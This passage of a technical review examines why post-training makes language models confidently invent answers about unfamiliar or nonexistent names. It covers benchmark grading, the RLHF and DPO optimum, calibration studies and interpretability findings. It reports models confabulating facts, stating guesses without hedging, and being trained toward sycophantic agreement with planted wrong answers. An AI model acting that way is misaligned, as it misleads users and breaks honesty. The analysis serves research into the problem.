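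| Chance of being right | No penalty | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 0% | 0 | −1.00 | −3.00 | −9.00 |

For an invented entity, every specific answer is wrong, so the last row applies. Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing and abstaining both score zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is strictly worse than guessing, but their proof assumes that some possible answer would earn a point, which isn't true here.

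The tie may not matter much in practice, because a model often can't tell an invented name from a real but obscure one. Suppose half the unfamiliar names in a test are real, and the model guesses correctly for a tenth of those. Then a guess about an unfamiliar name has a 5% chance of being right. Without a penalty, guessing on all of them raises the expected score, so a model could learn to guess about rare facts and carry the habit over to names that refer to nothing. With $t=0.75$, each guess loses 2.8 points on average.

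Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues inferred from this rubric that "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer, but they did not test it.

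Training with this rule as the reward, with $t=0.6$ and all the points doubled, led Kang and colleagues' model to abstain more on unfamiliar questions. Nobody has measured how strongly ordinary benchmarks influence post-training. Developers don't usually train on the benchmarks, so most of the influence would have to come from choosing training methods and checkpoints that score well.

That pressure probably still exists. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

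However, the grading argument gives little support to the claim that preference fine-tuning is the stage that causes confabulation. It applies to any training that developers steer by benchmark scores, and most directly to RLVR, where a program often scores both wrong answers and abstentions as zero. If a finished assistant guesses about invented names, the cause may not be its preference data. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced some kinds of hallucination, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

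### The "polite liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a philosophical case against RLHF, using Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about making an impression. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces the same pattern in a system without intentions. Raters reward answers that seem helpful, fluent and polite, and training adjusts the model to earn those rewards, which do not depend on whether the answers are true. The model therefore makes assertions whose confidence depends on how they will be received and not on the evidence for them.

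If the premise about rewards is right, the conclusion is reasonable and doesn't require a model to have beliefs or motives. It also explains why calibration isn't enough. In DeVilling's example, a perfectly calibrated model gets 35 of 50 questions right but states all 50 answers without hedging.

The evidence for the premise is much weaker than the argument built on it. DeVilling offers anecdotes and citations but no experiment. In one anecdote, a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and admitted only when challenged that it had no access to a clock. This is a good example of confabulation about missing information, but it doesn't show that RLHF was the cause, because a base model might well have given a time too. In another, the user asked for code using "the hypothetical library 'FastJSON'", and the model wrote some and claimed that the library is faster than the standard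 one. The speed claim was confabulated, but the code could count as following instructions, since the user had called the library hypothetical.

In Hosking and colleagues' regression, factual errors lowered quality scores, though by much less than refusals did, so the statement that "truth carries no gradient" in RLHF is also too strong. A weak and unreliable incentive to be accurate is a problem, but developers could fix it by improving the ratings, and DeVilling recommends training raters to penalise unjustified assertions.

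### Rating guidelines and degenerate inputs

Developers can tell raters what to value, so preference fine-tuning doesn't have to favor confident invention. Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence that instructions affect ratings. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores using whatever criteria they liked, while another checked for specific errors first. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to almost every type of error.

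But instructions don't make errors easy to find. The crowdworkers who missed most factual errors in assertive responses had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p for each pair of responses, at a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. Raters would probably need more time or expertise for guidelines that favour honesty to work.

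Preference data may also teach a model to decline to answer. In Becker and colleagues' biography test, refusals rose sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. A general preference for confident answers would be expected to reduce refusals.

None of these studies reports preferences on degenerate inputs separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept only grammatical and meaningful questions for their tests of jargon, length and formatting. Preference datasets built from real users' chats may contain some nonsense, and developers can add questions where the model should abstain. But a reward model trained on few or no comparisons for such inputs scores an invented answer by extrapolating from ordinary questions, where a direct answer is usually better than "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the result then depends on the default score the reward model has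 learned for unfamiliar answers.

If developers did collect comparisons on degenerate inputs, the ratings would probably be more reliable for some kinds than for others. A rater can see that "distribute" is not a repetition of " SolidGoldMagikarp", and can notice with careful reading that a question about a dose is missing a weight. Checking an invented train crash takes a web search, and finding no results doesn't prove that nothing happened. Incoherent professional questions are likely to be the hardest, because a rater without legal training may not realize that "fiduciary intensity" is meaningless and may prefer a reply that claims to explain it.

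## How preference fine-tuning concentrates probability on one answer

Under the objective that RLHF maximises, preference fine-tuning can make a model almost certain to give one invented answer even when the reward model scores it only slightly above another. The objective alone does not show how far real training concentrates probability, and nearly all the measurements use real facts rather than degenerate inputs.

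### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \sum_y \pi(y)=1,$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen model that training started from. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

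$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the 1 are the same for every answer, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

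Suppose the SFT model assigns equal probability to two towns as the site of an invented train crash, the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After fine-tuning, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring town become $e^{3}\approx 20$ to 1, a probability of 95%. Yet a reward gap of 0.3 means a judge would prefer that answer only 57% of the time. The model would also give it 57% of the time if $\beta$ were 1, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power.

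| Reward gap | Judges' preference | Model, $\beta=0.2$ | Model, $\beta=0.1$ | Model, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 81.8% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

Even text-davinci-003's near-certainty about "distribute" wouldn't need a strong preference for that answer. If $\beta$ was 0.1, a reward 0.71 higher than every alternative's would produce the whole increase in log-odds.

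The effect is weaker when the starting model spreads its probability over many possible crash locations than when only two are likely. If the model gives 20 towns equal probability and one has a lead of 0.3, that town ends up at 51%. It takes a lead of 0.6 to reach 95%.

The formula also applies to "I don't know". If the SFT model gives that reply 10% of the time and the reward model scores it 0.3 above every invented answer, its probability rises to 69%. If the reward model scores it 0.3 below them, its probability falls to about 0.6%. The objective magnifies differences in reward, so whether fine-tuning favours invention or abstention depends on which the reward model scores higher.

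Without the penalty term, the model would put all its probability on one answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of judges who split 51% to 49% between two answers. A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the majority's answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising the average reward pushes towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes that push.

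Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for a slightly different problem, in which the starting model already strongly favours one answer. If it favours that answer by 99 to 1 and the judges are evenly split, the RLHF optimum stays at 99 to 1, so the model rarely gives the answer that half the judges prefer. When they compared random pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting models usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, perhaps because the answers differed in length. Their remedy rewards varied output so that the model's probabilities match the judges' preferences. With $\beta=1$, it reduced the mismatch for Llama 2 7B from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure. Matching preferences is a sensible goal for questions of taste, but a model that names two towns for an invented crash in proportion to their popularity with judges is still confabulating.

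### Why the DPO loss keeps pushing

The DPO loss comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method starts from the same optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for both answers in a comparison and drops out of the difference. The loss therefore depends only on

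$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)},$$

which is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

This slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less as the margin grows. With $\beta=0.1$, the slope is about a tenth of its value at $\Delta=0$ when $\Delta=30$, and about a seventy-fifth when $\Delta=50$.

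This may seem to contradict the finite odds of 20 to 1 above. The difference comes from how much disagreement the data contain. Suppose the same pair appeared many times and a share $q$ of the judges preferred answer $a$. The average loss,

$$-q\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=q$. For $q=57.4\%$ and $\beta=0.1$, that gives $\Delta=3$, or odds of 20 to 1, exactly as in RLHF. But if each pair appears only once, $q$ is effectively 100% and no finite margin is large enough. (Reward models have a loss of the same form and so the same problem. Xiao and colleagues stopped training theirs early.)

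The slope doesn't depend on whether the preferred answer is true or whether the model has learned anything about the subject. Huang and colleagues use this in a theorem about a pair of answers on something the starting model has no information about, so both answers start out equally likely. They conclude that DPO drives the logit margin at the first token to infinity and the entropy to zero.

DPO keeps pushing up the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's, without limit. This doesn't necessarily concentrate probability on the preferred answer, because the ratio can grow while both answers become less likely. Suppose both start at a probability of 0.001, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.0005 and the rejected one to 0.0000005. Then $\Delta=\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ and the loss has fallen. The theorem also covers only pairs in the training data, not how the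 effect carries over to other questions.

Like DPO, SFT has an endless push, because its loss, $-\ln P(y^*)$, keeps falling until the example answer has a probability of 1. Variety in the examples usually stops it, since when similar questions have different answers, the best a model can do is match the frequencies of those answers. Huang and colleagues make a related argument, that the natural variety of human wording weakens the push in SFT.

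One alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with $(\beta\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$, which is lowest at a finite value, $\Delta=1/(2\beta)$. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO overfitted in a small synthetic test where IPO did not. The IPO target can still be large, since $\beta=0.1$ gives $\Delta=5$, which turns even odds into 148 to 1.

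### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence of the effect in a commercial model. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, and post-training made the match worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the report as a rare case of a developer documenting what RLHF does to calibration. However, the report compares a base model with a finished one, so its results don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT before it.

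In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. They measure a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, not its exact words. For each question, they sample 50 answers at temperature 1, group those that mean the same thing (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. This measure avoids the distortion that wordy answers cause in mean per-token probability.

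Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its training loss by slightly reducing the probability of its top answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no simple adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that training on next-token prediction finds these adjustments if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They tested this condition by training small add-ons to predict that distribution on school mathematics problems. The models that learned to do this most easily were also the best calibrated.

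Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The argument for expecting calibration applies to SFT but not to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, whose losses don't reward matching probabilities to frequencies. In the Zephyr series, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better. This comparison is among the clearer pieces of evidence that calibration is lost during preference fine-tuning, although the preference data changed along with the method.

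The theory barely applies to degenerate inputs because it predicts calibration only on questions that resemble a reasonable share of the training text, and questions about things that don't exist hardly do. To be calibrated on those questions alone, a base model would need to have almost no confidence in any specific answer, and the theory doesn't guarantee this.

A base model's better-calibrated confidence can be used to correct a fine-tuned model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without labelled answers. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO, the correction cut the calibration error on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4%.

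### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat template could cause some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The average calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. The changed weights account for about five sixths of the increase. This test is cleaner than Huang and colleagues' template test, because the prompts differed in little besides the template and the models only had to choose a letter. Like the other comparisons of base and finished models, it does not isolate any one training stage.

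They also found that tuned models rate the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appears in the assistant's turn, as if it were their own, than when it appears in the user's. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when confidence was the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

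Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, but the design made this likely. The models judged all four options in turn, and three were wrong, so almost any general drop in confidence would have improved calibration. The difference in confidence doesn't have this problem. It suggests that an assistant that has just invented a location for a crash may be a poor judge of whether it made the location up, though nobody ran the test on invented names.

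Rewarding confidence does not always have a large effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that gave +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 more for confident wording. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal odds for a reward gap of 2 would be $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to 1. After 750 steps, calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a statistically insignificant increase.

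This shows that the optimum poorly predicts how a short training run will change the model's answers to other questions. It doesn't refute the formula, since the exam contained no planted answers and the model had resisted them in two of three sampled prompts before training.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues provide the largest set of measurements. They gave five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, always took the most probable next token, and counted the confident errors. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show the share of answers above the 0.95 threshold that were wrong.

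| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Ratio | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Wrong when confident, base | Wrong when confident, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
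| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The ratios are large partly because the base models made so few confident errors. Fine-tuning also produced many more confident correct answers, from 1,406 to 4,996 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the last two columns show the error rate among confident answers. A calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 or more. All five base models meet that standard, but the tuned models' error rates are two to five times the 5% limit.

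The exact sizes are unreliable. In the template test, Qwen3-8B's increase was only 10.0 times, and the 35.4 figure is for LLaMA-3-8B. Without the template, the increases in that test ranged from 4.1 to 13.7 times. The number of confident errors given for Mistral-7B-Instruct also varies, with 1,366 in one place, 1,615 in another and 1,630 in a third.

In the main comparison, every tuned model is 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than its base model, but in a breakdown by data set, every tuned model is more accurate. This contradiction suggests that the two sets of results used different prompts or scoring methods, though the loss could be real, since Khalil and Mourad found one with matched prompts. Lower accuracy alone can't explain the tenfold rise in confident errors, because the tuned models made only 14% to 24% more errors in total. It does suggest that something other than training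 may have differed between the base and tuned models.

Huang and colleagues also found that 68% of Mistral's confident errors and 72% of Qwen3-8B's persisted over ten random samples at a temperature of 0.7. Much of this persistence follows from how they chose the errors. A three-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.86, so it should usually recur.

They report a larger effect on error detection. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer varies between samples. In base models, it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 78% of the time, but in tuned models it did so only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. The comparison may be unfair, because the tuned models' very similar figures for agreement between samples come from answers already selected for high confidence, which leaves little variation to detect.

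Finally, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which token it would favour at that point. In Mistral-7B, the logit margin stayed near zero for about 85% of the layers and then grew past 4 in the last few. Huang and colleagues say overconfidence arises in these last layers. But confident right answers showed the same late jump, and so did the base model's few confident errors. Answers were included only if they ended with a high probability, so all of them had to develop a large margin at some layer. The late jump therefore describes how confident answers form in general and doesn't show what fine-tuning changed.

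### The contributions of SFT, DPO and RLVR

Huang and colleagues ran the same 22,267 questions on each public checkpoint of Zephyr and Tülu 3, so results can be compared across training stages.

| Series | Stage | Confident errors | First-token entropy | First-token margin | Length of wrong answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (Mistral-7B) | Base | 186 | 3.148 | 1.586 | 3.2 |
| | SFT | 13 | 1.981 | 1.466 | 12.5 |
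| | DPO | 655 | 0.698 | 3.847 | 40.9 |
| Tülu 3 (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | Base | 63 | 3.625 | 1.256 | 2.6 |
| | SFT | 258 | 2.818 | 1.465 | 3.3 |
| | DPO | 621 | 2.150 | 1.776 | 3.5 |
| | RLVR | 852 | 1.936 | 2.024 | 3.2 |

The jump from 13 to 655 confident errors in the Zephyr series is less informative than it looks. The SFT model's long answers had pushed its confidence below the threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, compared with the base model's 1,341. The first-token measures are little help here either, because the DPO model's wrong answers were about 41 tokens long and probably often began with a word like "The".

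Tülu 3 is the better test because its answers stayed about three tokens long. The next table, calculated from Huang and colleagues' figures, shows how much of the total change occurred at each stage.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in confident errors | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| Fall in first-token entropy | 48% | 40% | 13% |
| Rise in first-token margin | 27% | 40% | 32% |

DPO contributed the most to the errors and the margin, but accounted for less than half of each. SFT reduced entropy more than DPO did, and it had the largest effect on how often confident answers were wrong. That rate rose from 4.1% in the base model to 8.0% after SFT, 11.6% after DPO and 13.5% after RLVR. Some of SFT's effect may come from a change in prompt format, because the base model had no chat template. Even so, these numbers don't show that preference fine-tuning is the only cause, or even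 the main one.

RLVR's contribution is significant because the method uses no preference data. The formula for the optimum applies to any reward, and a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates a reward gap of 1. A question about an invented name has no right answer to reward, so the effect would have to carry over from questions that have one.

A second mechanism operates when developers use this kind of training on factual questions. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a right answer also reinforces any false statement in the reasoning before it. In their example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after suggesting that the mountain is in Arizona. They turned such statements into multiple-choice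 questions and tested six models before and after this training. The models' tendency to pick their own falsehood rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. The models also became less likely to abstain on these questions. The effect was just as strong for statements that a model had retracted within its reasoning.

Here, training has turned a confabulation into something like a memory. But in their main runs, Atmakuru and Goyal left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made the effect larger. The effect also can't explain the rise in Tülu 3, whose RLVR stage didn't use factual questions.

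### Limiting the margin

If endless margin growth is the problem, a limit on the margin should help. Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M_{\max})\big), \qquad M_{\max} = 3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\right),$$

where $H$ is the starting model's entropy at the first token and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches the ceiling, the pair no longer affects the weights. The ceiling is lower when the starting model is more uncertain, so that training can't add as much confidence where there was little to begin with.

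The ceiling limits $\beta\Delta$, which isn't what its name suggests. For an entropy of 3 and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 2.85, not much below the maximum of 3.8. With $\beta=0.1$, it permits $\Delta=28.5$, which would multiply the odds between two answers by more than a trillion. In a long answer this amount spreads over many tokens, but in an answer of one or two tokens the limit would have almost no effect. Huang and colleagues describe the method as keeping the first-token logit margin below 3.8, but that margin is a different quantity from $\beta\Delta$.

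In a test of the method, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained for up to ten passes through 3,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Accuracy, bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
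| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

After eight passes, the bounded version made 850 (35.3%) fewer confident errors without losing accuracy. But the model still became more confident overall. Between the first and tenth pass, its calibration error rose from 0.279 to 0.363 while its accuracy stayed the same, which implies that its average confidence rose by about 8 percentage points.

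The first row is the most relevant to the question. A single pass of ordinary DPO added only 15 confident errors to the existing 1,615, or 26 in a repeat run. With comparisons from Anthropic's preference data, it added 103. Confident errors increased as $\beta$ decreased, as the formula predicts, from 1,595 at $\beta=0.2$ to 1,701 at $\beta=0.05$. These effects are small, and large ones appear only when the model trains repeatedly on the same few thousand comparisons, which looks like ordinary overfitting. A full-scale preference stage uses far more data, so this experiment may understate its effect, but it is the closest Huang and colleagues come to separating the effect of DPO from that of a change in data and format.

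Qwen3-8B was an exception to the pattern. Its margin showed no runaway growth under DPO, and the bounded version made about 3% more confident errors than the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial entropy. But their theorem predicts the strongest growth where the starting model is most uncertain, so this result counts against their theory.

### What these errors have to do with invented names

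All of these questions have real answers, and most of the confident errors look like confusion between real things. Huang and colleagues sorted the errors in a sample of 500. In 44% of them, the model had picked a close neighbour of the right answer, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. In 32%, it had chosen something more prominent or typical, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. In another 15%, it had confused people of the same period. In the remaining 9%, the model seemed to have nothing to work from, as when it invented founding dates for obscure universities. These errors most resemble what happens with a degenerate input, but there is no separate count of how fine-tuning affected them.

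A model can assign high probabilities to its tokens and still say it is unsure when asked to. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues told tuned models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Qwen3-8B had given both right and wrong answers with probabilities above 0.95. Under the instruction, it avoided 75% of these confident errors, almost always by declining to answer, but it also lost 35% of the confident right answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct hardly responded to the instruction and avoided only 8% of its confident errors.

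The models' internal states support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using activations from Mistral-7B's middle layer. Given one of each, the classifiers ranked them correctly about 75% of the time before DPO and 77% after ten passes of DPO. Even this excessive amount of preference fine-tuning had not erased the difference between right and wrong answers from the model's internal states.

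## How an assistant model decides whether it recognises a name

The classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained could distinguish right answers from wrong ones inside Mistral-7B, but an internal difference like this affects a model's replies only if the model uses it. Research on the internal workings of several assistants suggests that some use a related signal, which reflects whether a name is familiar.

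This research suggests that a base model guesses about unfamiliar things, post-training teaches it to decline, and recognising a name suppresses this habit. A model would then confabulate when it wrongly recognises a name, or if it was never trained to decline. This counts against the simpler suspicion that a base model shows confusion about unfamiliar things and RLHF teaches it to hide this.

### Recognition in the base model

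Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the models on their attributes, such as a player's birthplace. A name counted as known if a model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. The unknown names were mostly real but obscure.

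At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j,$$

where most of the activations $a_j$ are zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and work out what it represents from the texts that activate it. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated

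$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on whose last token the feature was active. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by their lowest score of the four. A feature that detected only obscure basketball players would therefore rank low. They found known-name features in the same way, with the sign reversed. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

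In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the top unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men". Their activations had almost no correlation with the probability the model had given to the token, so neither feature simply tracked how predictable the text was.

A further test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which are closer to invented names.

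| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The features tend to separate known names from unknown ones, but with many errors. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on more than a fifth of songs that were probably not in the model's training data, perhaps because new titles reuse words from old ones.

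These autoencoders came from public collections, and the Gemma ones were built on the base models, so some ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar names exists before post-training. To see whether the chat model uses it, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B's chat version 100 questions about unknown names while steering it, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its hidden state. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to nearly 100%, and preventing the model from writing to that direction greatly reduced them. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering.

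The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals at all. Steering also needed large doses, about twice the size of the hidden state. The replies about Leo Barnhorst, a player Gemma 2 2B didn't recognise, show how inconsistent the results can be. Without steering, the chat model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a dose of 400 it replied that it couldn't find any information about him, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

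The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. Certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, normally carry facts about a name to the position where the model produces its answer. Steering towards "unknown" in Gemma 2 2B made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous. The results were less consistent in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-name feature had a clearer effect on attention than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, while the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

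Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism already present in the base model. Google's report on Gemma 2 supports this, since it mentions training data that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. But the experiment links features from a base model to the behaviour of a finished chat model, so it can't show whether SFT or RLHF made the connection.

### The default reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku

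In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million interpretable features in place of the original neurons. This let them map which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt, and test the map by changing those features in the original model.

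The main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When the prompt was the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked it to say in one word which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues plausibly attribute the apology to fine-tuning, but both replies came from the same fine-tuned weights, and only the format differed. The unfinished sentence also made a sport almost the only natural completion. The two replies show that the habit of declining depends on the chat format, but they are weaker evidence about how the original base model behaved.

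In the chat version, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed more strongly against answering. These are active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that respond to the chat format itself activate this group, so it seems to be on by default for any question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further.

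In the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive, and the model replied "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

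Other interventions fit the account less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and features generally had to be activated much more strongly than normal to have a useful effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The method also gave them satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples are skewed towards cases where it worked.

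The same mechanism can produce a confabulation without any interference. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Substantially suppressing them made the model decline the question about Karpathy too.

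Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such misfires to the model recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is slightly different. The model chose a deep-learning paper, which fits his field, so it had learned something about him, but not the fact the user wanted. Recognising a name is therefore a poor test of whether the model has learned a particular fact.

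### Declining in response to a cue

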